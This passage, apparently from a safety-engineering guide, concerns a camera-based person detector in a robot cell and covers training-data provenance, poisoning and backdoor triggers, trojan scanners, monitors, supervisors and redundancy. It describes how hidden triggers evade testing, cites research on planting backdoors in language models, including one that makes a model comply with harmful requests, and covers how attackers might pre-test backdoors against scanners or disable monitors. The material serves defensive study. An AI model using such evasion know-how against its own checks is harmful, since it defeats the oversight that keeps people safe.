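| Collection | Hardly any images from the night shift | Someone slips in images with a hidden trigger | The network misses people at night, or anyone wearing the trigger | Known sources, provenance record, signed originals | The origin of any image the assessor picks |
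| Labelling | Instructions do not mention kneeling people | An annotator deletes outlines on purpose | The network treats some people as floor | Second annotator, personal accounts | Disagreement rates by posture, relabelled sample |
| Training | Someone uses an old version of the data | Someone alters data or code on a rented computer | The network differs from the one the builder intended | Fixed versions, integrity check before each run | Record of the run, results of a repeat run |
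| Storage of weights | A disk error changes some values | Someone swaps the parameter file | The stop function may fail in any way | Signed file, few people with write access | A failed attempt to load an altered file |
| Delivery | A technician installs the wrong version | Someone tampers with the package on the way | The cell runs a network nobody tested for it | Signed package naming the version and the cell | Version on the machine matches the approved one |
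| Live input | The lens is dirty or the stream freezes | Someone replays an old recording | The network judges the wrong scene | Signed and timed images, plausibility checks | Results with frozen, dark and replayed images |
| Logs | The clock is wrong or the disk is full | Someone deletes entries after an accident | The cause stays in the system | Records that nobody can overwrite, copy elsewhere | Reconstruction of a staged incident |

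The weights are the network's parameters. The evidence column lists mostly demonstrations, because a written procedure shows only what people are supposed to do. For example, an assessor can quickly check whether the provenance record works by picking 20 training images and asking who took each one, when and with which camera.

### Provenance and configuration control

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, puts provenance, access rights and quality measures under configuration control for the model's whole life. It suggests a process like the one in ISO 26262 for configuring vehicle software. For the cell, each version of the network must therefore be linked to one exact version of the images, labels, training program and settings. If the network fails to detect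 a person, the builder can then find out what data it was trained on.

The usual tool is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A *digital signature* on the hash also shows who approved the file. NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who makes a change sign the new version. Permanently cropping or mirroring an image counts as a change and creates a new entry. The database should let people add entries but not overwrite them. Before every training run, developers check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

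These checks work well against later tampering but don't detect images that were already malicious when they were signed. This matters most for data from the internet. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the picture, which is called *split-view poisoning*. According to the guidance, buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000 and in some cases only $60. If the list's compilers publish a hash of each image, users can discard any picture that has changed since. A builder that photographs its own factory avoids the problem, unless its network starts from a model that another company trained on such a collection.

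### Labels and the failure analysis of training

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) points out that neural networks can learn well despite random label errors, so avoiding systematic ones is critical. If annotators carelessly miss 1 in 100 people, the network still learns what a person looks like from the other 99. If they miss every kneeling person because the instructions define a person as "standing or walking", the network learns to classify kneeling people as floor. Both cases could produce the same number of wrong labels, so an assessor should ask for error rates by posture, clothing and lighting.

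The paper turns such concerns into goals, and then into verifiable requirements. One goal is a labelling process that ensures accurate labels, and one requirement under it is that the process follows established quality guidelines. Compliance is easy to audit, but the labels can still be wrong if the guidelines are bad. A better test is to have people who have not read the original instructions independently relabel a sample.

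Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 proposes a *process failure mode and effects analysis* (PFMEA) for the whole training process. Manufacturers have long used this method for production lines. The team lists every step, asks how each could go wrong and what would follow, and rates each possible failure's severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), usually from 1 to 10. The product S × O × D is the *risk priority number*, and the team improves the steps with the highest numbers first.

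The clause has two short paragraphs and covers bias and limitations in training, so a builder has to look elsewhere for details. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives scales that tie the ratings to frequencies. Occurrence ranges from below 0.01 per cent to above 5 per cent, and the probability that a failure goes undetected from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) helps find the failures. It applies guide words such as "less" and "more" to each step of the machine learning process, where they refer to the amount of data. It lists causes of low accuracy, such as labelling mistakes and missing data. It also lists poisoning at the collection step, with a provenance-based detector as the remedy.

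If the cell's annotators draw 50,000 outlines and get 2 per cent wrong, they make 1,000 errors. A second annotator who overlooks one error in ten leaves 100 uncorrected. But if both annotators follow the instructions that leave out kneeling people, the second will overlook nearly all the errors this omission causes. The detection rating for this failure should therefore be poor, even if the second annotator catches most other errors.

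The risk priority number can also rank a nuisance above a potentially fatal failure. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. For safety functions, the team should deal with every failure rated high in severity, whatever its risk priority number. Occurrence ratings mean little for poisoning or any other deliberate attack, but the PFMEA can still show where an attacker could intervene and which check would catch the attack.

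The analysis takes modest effort. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of text-to-image systems, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours analysing each part of development, such as building the training set. A single analyst will miss things that an annotator or a shift supervisor would know, and the medical paper relays strong advice to have a team from several professions set the ratings.

### How a hidden trigger gets past the tests

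A *trigger* is a pattern that makes a poisoned model misbehave, and the planted behaviour is called a *backdoor*. Suppose an attacker adds images to the cell's training set in which workers wear a shirt with a particular emblem and are not outlined. The network can reduce its training error by learning to find people but ignore anyone wearing the emblem. This exception does not increase its error on ordinary images, so it still finds everyone else as well as before.

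The builder now tests the network on 10,000 new images from the factory and gets the same result as for a clean network, because nobody in the images wears the emblem. Another 100,000 such images would not help. Coverage criteria for test data do not solve this, since they describe conditions that somebody has thought of, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469 describes the same problem in terms of neurons that normal data never activate.

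*BadDet+* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a specific T-shirt made a detector overlook the person wearing it. It also describes an attack that changes only the images, so even a perfect review of the labels would not detect it. Triggers that researchers paste into images digitally often work poorly on real objects, such as traffic signs. This makes an attack on a factory floor harder, but a builder cannot rely on that difficulty, because later work improved the results by training with photographs of physical triggers.

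The printed jacket exploits weaknesses that an untampered network already has, while the emblem relies on a backdoor. The attacker can therefore choose something inconspicuous instead of computing a pattern for the finished network. Backdoors can also make a detector mistake one object for another or report objects that are not there. In the cell, detections of nonexistent people would cause false stops, as would a photograph held in front of the camera.

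### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers long measured the effort of a poisoning attack as the share of training data the attacker must poison, which suggested that large data sets offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double their usual amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran every combination three times.

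Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

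The team found the same pattern when they planted other behaviours. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller data set) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This result weakens the case for one of the NSA's recommendations from five months earlier, which was to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples and make the model "forget" them. Mixing in more clean text did not prevent the attack. Training on clean text *after* the poisoning slowly weakened one of the backdoors, so the order seems to matter. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the full safety training of a commercial model. A behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish might also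 need more poisoned examples.

The number 250 does not apply to a camera network, and the results for image models are less uniform. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned models trained on pairs of images and captions. In attacks on single images, success levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per target image. In its backdoor tests, success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then hardly changed, which is consistent with the number mattering. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) examined models that answer questions about pictures. Image triggers that worked poorly with 1 per cent poisoned data became reliable at about 5 per cent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data was too little to plant any backdoor in a similar model. The share and the number of poisoned images rose together in that experiment, so it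 cannot show which made the difference.

None of these models was a person detector, so they can't be used to derive a safe limit for the cell. A rule such as "at most 0.1 per cent of images from unverified sources" would be unwise in any case, because it would allow up to 300 such images in a set of 300,000 and more in a larger set.

### What detection achieves

If tests with ordinary images cannot reveal a backdoor, the builder can look for traces of it in the finished network. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on this from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* searches the parameters for statistical anomalies. It is fast but works less well on large networks. *Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger by computing which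 small pattern would change the network's output most reliably. It takes more computing time but was arguably more successful.

For object detectors, the programme's best documented tool is ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion. On 594 detectors, about half of them poisoned, it classified 94 per cent correctly on average, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from simpler image classifiers. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older scanners would have taken about 50 hours.

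A rate of 94 per cent is useful but falls far short of proof. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on the market has a backdoor, and that the scanner misses 6 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 6 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would probably find the backdoored one but also raise about 60 false alarms. An attacker can improve a backdoored model's odds of passing by testing it with the same scanner before releasing it.

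Backdoors with less reliable triggers can be harder to find. Four teams had scanners that separated clean from poisoned language models perfectly, but when evaluators tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Such backdoors are not always harder to find, since most scanners in an earlier round with smaller language models lost little accuracy on them. An attacker who can enter the cell several times can still use a trigger that works only some of the time.

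Some of a trojan scanner's false alarms are useful. The programme found that clean models can develop *natural trojans*, for example when a network relies on grass to recognise cows. For functional safety, it hardly matters whether anyone planted the weakness. If the scanner reports that a yellow stripe stops the model from detecting people, the builder has to correct this even if the stripe is only the edge of a pallet.

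Another approach cleans each image before the network processes it. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan et al., 2026) damages copies of the image in various ways, for instance with blur or artificial snow, and repairs them with an image-generating model. It then keeps only the objects that the detector finds consistently. In one test with a trigger that made the detector mislabel objects, the attack success rate fell to 1.5 per cent, and the detector's mean average precision, a common measure of detection quality, rose from 0.4 to 52.0 per cent. In the cell, though, the problem is people disappearing from the detector's output. Processing many copies of every image would also delay the stop, so the method may suit an offline check of recorded images better than a stop function.

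*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that many backdoor defenses for image classifiers assume one label per image, while an object detector reports many objects at once. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that many of these defenses degrade or fail on detectors and recommends combining several protections. According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a known backdoor without harming the network is still unsolved. A builder who finds a backdoor should discard the network and train a new one from data with a known history.

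### Pretrained models and outside training services

Builders of camera networks usually start with a network that another company has trained on millions of general images, then fine-tune it with their own. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the parameters, which makes all earlier proofs about the model obsolete. A backdoor in the original network, however, may survive fine-tuning.

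The NSA advises customers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their models and data contain no *known* compromised data. Such a certificate creates liability and may make the supplier more careful, but a supplier can sign it honestly while unaware of a backdoor. It is more useful to ask which data sets went into the model, which earlier models it builds on and how the supplier filtered the data. If the supplier can't answer, a smaller model with a documented history may be the better choice, even if somewhat less accurate.

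TR 5469 warns that when a builder trains a network on rented computers, encrypting the data or disguising the labels protects the builder's intellectual property, but someone at the service could still manipulate the training data. It suggests two measures for the finished network. In *pruning*, the builder feeds the network clean images, removes neurons that hardly respond and tests it again, since a backdoor may depend on neurons that are normally idle. The builder then retrains the network lightly on data that never left the builder's premises.

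A neuron that hardly responds to ordinary images may recognise a worker lying on the floor, so the builder has to repeat the tests for rare postures after pruning. Retraining also creates a new version that needs its own verification. Repeating the training on the builder's own computer, if affordable, gives an assessor stronger evidence. The resulting network will not be identical to the original, but a clear difference between their results on the same test images would need an explanation.

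### Weights, live images and logs in the factory

Once the builder has approved a network, its parameter file needs a signature made with a secret key that is not stored in the cell. The cell's computer checks the signature at every start and does not release the robot if the signature is invalid. The signed package should also contain the settings for the monitored floor area, because even a perfect network cannot protect people if it monitors the wrong area. However, a poisoned network that the builder has unknowingly approved will also pass this check.

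For live images, TR 5469 calls it a sensible precaution to remove input patterns that cannot occur. In the cell, a simple program could check that the brightness is within the normal range, that each image is newer than the last, and that painted marks on the floor appear in the right places. The marks would reveal a turned camera. If a check fails, the robot stops. These checks do not replace control over the training data, because a worker in a shirt with an emblem could plausibly appear and would pass them. Checks that are too strict also cause false stops, for instance in low winter sun.

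Logs can reveal that the images are changing. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest natural drift, while abrupt ones more probably point to an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an abrupt change might also have a harmless cause, such as the factory issuing new reflective jackets. Staff should investigate abrupt changes in either case. A backdoor doesn't affect the statistics until someone uses it, so the absence of an abrupt change is no evidence that the network is free of backdoors.

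### Deletion duties against safety evidence

Keeping a lot of data for a long time helps both security and safety, but privacy law restricts it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can demand deletion in some cases, such as when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. Exceptions include data the organisation needs to fulfil a legal obligation or defend itself against legal claims.

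The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation, including test results, for at least ten years. Manufacturers cannot assume that this duty covers every picture of a worker, because test results are distinct from the images used in the tests. The NSA faces the same conflict between keeping and deleting data. It recommends a database that nobody can overwrite but concedes that people may need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

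Suppose the cell's test set contains 150 images of people kneeling behind pallets, and the network finds all of them. If the images are independent, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that the network misses fewer than 2 per cent of such people. Then a worker who posed for 120 of the images leaves the company and demands their deletion. The old result remains in the report, but nobody can repeat the test on the next version of the network. If that version finds everyone in the remaining 30 images, the builder can only claim, with the same confidence, that it misses fewer than about 10 per cent.

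The original claim was weaker than it looked, though. Pictures of the same person in the same overalls are not independent, so 120 of them provide little evidence about anyone else. A test set of 50 people with three images each would have been better evidence and would have lost only three images, so the better test design would also have made privacy easier to protect.

The builder can avoid much of the remaining conflict before taking the first picture:

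- **Use paid performers for staged scenes.** A contract that covers testing for the life of the product is a firmer basis than the consent of employees, who may feel unable to refuse and can later withdraw it.
- **Blur faces only after checking the effect.** A network may use the head to recognise a person. The builder should compare results on blurred and original images before deleting the originals.
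- **Keep the pictures apart from the permanent record.** The record holds only the hash, the posture and the test result. The pictures are stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each person. Destroying a key makes that person's pictures unreadable and leaves the record intact.

With the last measure, an assessor can still see that a test took place and its result, but can't check the label against the picture. The entry may also remain personal data for as long as someone can link it to the worker. And deleting a picture from the training set does not change a network already trained on it.

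Incident data need a different rule because nobody can stage incidents in advance. Saving 20 seconds of video for each of the cell's 87,600 entries a year would produce almost 490 hours of recordings of people at work. Most of this footage would be of no use to a safety engineer, but a suspicious manager could use it to monitor workers. A better system would overwrite recordings after a day and keep a sequence only when an event triggers it to do so.

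The event that triggers saving a sequence should come from a device independent of the network, such as a door contact or the laser scanner. If the memory saves sequences only when the network detects a person, it discards those in which the network missed someone, which the builder most needs. When the scanner detects a person and the network does not, the system keeps the sequence, and an engineer examines it within a few days. A small random sample of ordinary entries lets the builder check for people whom both devices missed. The builder can then delete everything else on schedule and explain to workers and the data protection authority why it has kept each remaining sequence.

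## Designing a system that stays safe when the model fails

Signed files and clean training data make errors rarer, but the builder of the robot cell still has to plan for the network reporting an empty floor when someone is standing on it. According to clause 10 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), an architecture that tolerates a failure is preferable to only improving the quality of the AI. The clause describes three architectures, which builders can combine: a monitor that switches to a simple backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, and redundant models that vote.

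### A monitor with a simple backup

The AI controls the machine while a separate component, called a *monitor*, watches for trouble. If the monitor detects any, it disconnects the AI and hands control to a backup that does not use AI. The backup usually performs worse but is easier to prove safe. In the robot cell, the backup only has to stop the robot.

A monitor can check the network's input, its output or its internal activity. It might reject an image that is much darker than the training images, raise an alarm when a detected person vanishes in the middle of the floor, or flag an unusual pattern of neuron activity. The network's confidence is unreliable because classifiers are often wrong with high confidence.

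Such checks catch many accidental failures, including a frozen video stream or a crashed program, as well as crude attacks like covering the lens. They would probably miss the printed jacket. The image is sharp and recent, and "empty floor" is the most common output in the cell, so nothing looks unusual if the network fails to detect the wearer from the moment they enter. To detect this person, the monitor needs independent information about the floor, which the laser scanner can supply.

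*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, requires the monitor in this design to be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to that component. For example, if a monitor checks only image quality, detecting a kneeling worker still depends entirely on the network.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a monitor and a backup into a small rover that drives along a corridor. A neural network steers the rover, and the monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup caps its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1 metre a second, and then stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered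 a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.

The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 metres a second. The backup slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor safely. The team simulated the attack with a multiplier it had built in for this purpose, so the test showed that the speed cap worked but didn't show whether the system could resist an intruder. The network also steered by the same lidar distances that the monitor used, so a lidar fault could have misled both.

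### A supervisor that limits the output

A *supervisor* leaves the AI in control but limits its commands to a safe range. The simplest version is a fixed speed limit. A fixed limit has to suit the worst case, though, and a very strict one leaves the AI so little to decide that there is no reason to use AI.

The limit can instead depend on the situation. In the cells from *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a laser scanner measures the distance *d* to the nearest person. The robot stops if *d* is below an inner boundary *d*₀ and runs at full speed if it is above an outer boundary *d*₁. In between, the permitted share of full speed rises in a straight line:

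s(*d*) = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres, a person 2 metres away halves the robot's speed.

A heavy arm cannot stop instantly, so the supervisor has to act before the situation becomes dangerous. *Barrier functions* are a mathematical way to do this. The engineer defines a safety margin *h* that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For the robot cell, it could be the distance to the person minus the distance that person can walk before the arm stands still. If the person is 1.2 metres away and walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop, then

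*h* = 1.2 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.08 metres

The situation is already unsafe, although the person is more than a metre from the arm. If the arm moved more slowly and could stop in 0.5 seconds, the margin would be 0.4 metres.

The supervisor then limits how fast the margin may shrink. A common rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, much as a careful driver brakes more gently into a parking space than towards a distant traffic light. If the margin starts above zero and the supervisor can always enforce the rule, it never falls below zero. This guarantee depends on the assumptions in the formula. A worker who runs at 3 metres a second breaks them, and so does a worn brake.

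For some machines, it is hard to know when the backup can still help. Nesti and colleagues also controlled an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a rotating arm. They calculated a region of positions and speeds from which a simple controller could recover the balance. When a strong push drove the pendulum towards the edge of this region, the monitor switched to the simple controller. Waiting until the rod was clearly falling would have been too late. The monitor switched back once the rod was steady. The system ran on a 4-millisecond cycle.

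A supervisor stops dangerous commands, such as a demand for too much speed, whether they result from poor training, a memory fault, a poisoned data set, an intruder on the AI's computer or any other cause. But it depends on correct information about the surroundings. If it relied on the network in the robot cell to locate people, it would allow full speed next to someone wearing the printed jacket, so the distance has to come from the scanner.

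### Several models that vote

With *redundancy*, several models do the same job and a voting rule combines their outputs. If any one network can stop the robot, a person goes undetected only if all of them miss that person, but the false stops of all the networks add up. A majority rule reduces false stops, but if two of three networks miss a person, they outvote the one that detected them. For a stop function, the cautious rule is usually to stop on a single detection. Engineers call this "one out of two" when there are two channels, and *SafeDSE* (2026), a paper on choosing safety architectures, describes it as a pair that runs only while both channels agree.

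Voting works well when only one copy fails, for instance because its computer crashes or an attacker replaces its parameter file, but it helps little when all the copies make the same mistake. Three networks trained on the same labels will probably all miss kneeling workers if the labelling instructions left those workers out. TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with *diversity*. Different teams could develop the networks with separate labelling rules and training data, and the networks could run on different hardware or use different sensors.

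In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how many errors such models share. They ran object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. One small detector from the widely used YOLO family was wrong about 19.4 per cent of objects. This detector and a second YOLO model were both wrong in 15.6 per cent of cases, so the second could correct few of the first one's errors. With a detector of a different design, the overlap fell to 7.8 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 3 per cent.

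Each additional model helped less than the one before. In one test, all five models were wrong together in 4.4 per cent of cases, or about 1 in 23. Five independent models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would all be wrong in about 1 case in 3,000. The test used simulated street scenes, and the figures for a factory floor would differ, but a builder who multiplies the error rates of several networks is likely to greatly underestimate how often they all fail together.

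### Calculating with two channels

A camera and a laser scanner differ much more than two networks do. Suppose that either can stop the robot and that each misses 1 entry in 10,000. If their misses are independent, the number of undetected entries per hour is

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

One undetected entry in ten million hours is a tenth of the upper limit for SIL 2. As before, comparing missed detections with a SIL figure is only an illustrative convention.

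The multiplication assumes that people whom the network misses are no harder for the scanner to detect than anyone else, which may be wrong. Suppose a pallet has a permanent place in the cell, and the builder has set the scanner to ignore that patch of floor. A worker kneeling behind the pallet is hard for the network to recognise and hidden from the scanner's beam. An event that defeats several supposedly independent protections at once is a *common cause failure*. Steam from a cleaning machine or a technician who configures both devices with the wrong floor area could have the same effect.

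If the scanner misses 1 per cent of the entries that the network misses, the result is

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is ten times the SIL 2 limit. The scanner could still miss only 1 in 10,000 entries overall, so testing each device separately would not reveal the problem. To stay within the limit, the scanner can miss at most 1 in 1,000 of the people whom the network misses. In normal operation, the network misses only one person in 1,000 hours, so waiting for enough examples would take too long. It is better to find the postures and places in which the network is most likely to miss people and test the scanner on those.

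If an attacker blinds the network, only the scanner can still detect entries, and the rate of undetected entries rises to one per 1,000 hours for as long as the attack lasts.

| Situation | Undetected entries | Compared with the SIL 2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 10 million hours | One tenth |
| Scanner misses 1% of the network's misses | 1 in 100,000 hours | 10 times |
| Attacker blinds the network | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1,000 times |
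| Attacker blinds both | 10 in every hour | 10 million times |

The average over a longer period depends on *f*, the share of operating time that attacks fill. It stays within the limit if

*f* × 1/1,000 + (1 − *f*) × 1/10,000,000 ≤ 1/1,000,000

This gives an *f* of about 0.09 per cent, or just under eight hours a year for a cell that runs day and night.

An average of this kind hides the risk during the attack. People who enter the cell in those eight hours are 10,000 times more likely than usual to go undetected, however many months passed without an attack. Nobody can estimate *f* reliably either, because attackers choose when to attack. It is safer to assume that the network detects nobody and check whether the scanner function is acceptable by itself. If that function meets SIL 2 without the network, an attack on the camera removes only extra protection.

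The scanner can also be attacked. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure in a lidar. Testing a lidar with mirrors and shiny surfaces is therefore useful for both safety and security.

### Attacks that work on several models

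A second network is an unreliable replacement for a scanner, because a pattern computed to fool one network often fools the other. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) explains that an attacker can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and then use it against a different, unknown one. This is called *transfer*, and it works when the models share a weakness, for instance because they rely on similar features of the image.

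Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well attacks transfer between 11 vision models for driving. An attack on one object detector also lowered the mean average precision of a model that traces objects' outlines, from 19.8 to 1.5 per cent. The two models had different tasks but the same *backbone*, the part that extracts features from the image. A detector with the same overall design but a different backbone fell from 31.8 to 17.0 per cent. The different backbone reduced the damage, but the detector still lost almost half of its score.

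These attacks altered the digital image, whereas *AdvSerial* (2026) tests physical patches against pedestrian detectors for fixed cameras, which is closer to the situation in the robot cell. A patch computed for one YOLO version succeeded against another in 87 per cent of cases. YOLO patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector, in only 4 to 30 per cent of cases. Patches for a detector based on a transformer, another type of network, fooled YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, but YOLO patches fooled the transformer-based detector in only 16 to 62 per cent of cases.

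A low transfer rate between YOLO and Faster R-CNN under one attack method may not hold for another, so it doesn't show that the two make a good pair. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between these two types in both directions, using patches computed by a different method.

Using different sensors does not guarantee independence if trained models interpret their data. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes computer-designed objects that simultaneously fool a camera detector and a detector that combines several sensors. When the researchers replaced the camera detector with one the attack had not been designed for, the objects still fooled both detectors in 53.7 per cent of cases. The robot cell's scanner complements the camera better because it contains no trained model. It stops the robot when any object interrupts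 its beam in the protected area, regardless of any pattern printed on the object.

Two networks can still be useful as an alarm. Chen and colleagues compare the objects that two models detect and treat the image as suspicious if too few of them match. For most pairs of models, this method scored above 95 per cent at separating attacked from clean images, on a scale where guessing gives 50. However, each attack targeted only one model of a pair, and at least some of the attacks made the models detect objects that were not there, which rarely matched between the two. In the robot cell, the danger is that a person goes undetected. If both models miss the wearer of the jacket, both outputs show an empty floor and there is no alarm.

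### How well monitors detect errors

Monitors also make errors, so a builder needs to know what fraction of the network's errors the monitor misses and how often it raises false alarms.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain, another compared brightness and similar image properties with the training data, and the third looked for unusual activity inside the network. The network made errors on about 20 per cent of 2,212 simulated images. Together, the monitors caught roughly half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results for 31 per cent of all images.

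The monitors had very different strengths. When the researchers added light noise to the images, the brightness monitor rejected almost all of them, including the two thirds that the network still processed correctly. Under the heaviest noise, the monitor inside the network caught fewer than 6 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

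A monitor built for one type of error can do better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognise images in which a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general vision model and raises an alarm if the two are inconsistent. On a difficult collection of everyday photographs, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share of people detected in the images that the monitor accepted rose from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent, but about 15 per cent were still missed. On unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches and paintings, the average share rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The researchers did not test attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker could design an input to fool both models.

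### The FAME experiment

With the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), engineers write a rule for the network's behaviour, and a tool turns it into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested it in a driving simulator with a pedestrian detector. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

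In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without any sign of a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one scenario, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor had kept track of the pedestrian and detected the error because someone so close could not have vanished.

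The detection rate of 93.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang defined a failure as the network breaking the same rule that the monitor checked, which helped produce a high rate. The test also included only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as about 79 per cent.

In both missed cases, the network had mistaken a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must not report a statue where there is a pedestrian. A simulator can check this because it has data on what is actually there. A monitor on the road lacks this data unless another sensor provides it. For the same reason, a monitor that relies only on the network's output has nothing to track if the network never detects a person, which is what the printed jacket is meant to cause.

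FAME would still be useful in the robot cell. A rule such as "a person who disappears from the image must have been near the exit" would flag the disappearance of a worker who kneels in the middle of the floor. FAME can ensure that the monitor follows this rule exactly, but the engineers have to think of the rule first.

### What safe stops cost

A false alarm rate that sounds low can make a machine unusable. If the camera in the robot cell delivers 10 images a second, a monitor with false alarms on 5 per cent of them would raise 1,800 an hour. FAME had no false alarms in 100 runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. If that rate applied to each of the cell's 240 entries a day, there could be almost nine false stops a day. At five minutes per restart, the cell would lose about 43 minutes of production a day, and somebody would be tempted to bypass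 the monitor.

The builder can reduce false stops by requiring an alarm in several consecutive images. However, waiting for three more images delays the stop by 0.3 seconds and adds about half a metre to the protected area, so more people trigger the stop just by passing. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

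Slowing down is often a good compromise. In the Korean motor factory, Kim and colleagues let the robot continue at 70 per cent of its normal speed when something was only in the outer zone. A false alarm there causes a delay of a few seconds instead of a restart. The reduced speed must be low enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it.

Some machines cannot simply stop when the model fails. Sudden braking on a clear motorway can cause a collision, and an aircraft has to keep flying. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem in walking robots, whose stopping time depends on how they keep their balance and where they are in their step. The robot may also be walking towards a person, so engineers have to include both speeds when they calculate the safe distance. Such machines need a backup that can control them for a while,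 which is much harder to build and prove safe than a switch that cuts the power to a robot arm.

### Protecting the monitor

An attacker who cannot fool the monitor may try to disable it. In the robot cell, changing one threshold in a settings file could make the monitor accept any image. The thresholds therefore need to be signed in the same way as the network's parameters. Ideally, no single person or update service can change both the network and the monitor, because one stolen password would otherwise defeat both.

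The monitor also needs protection against accidental interference. If it runs on the same computer as the neural network, a memory leak in the network's software could slow it down until its alarm comes too late. SafeDSE cites a rule from IEC 61508 that if one system contains software for different integrity levels, engineers must develop all of it to the highest level unless they can show that the parts are independent. Developing a neural network and its large software libraries to that level is hardly feasible, so the builder has to separate them from the monitor.

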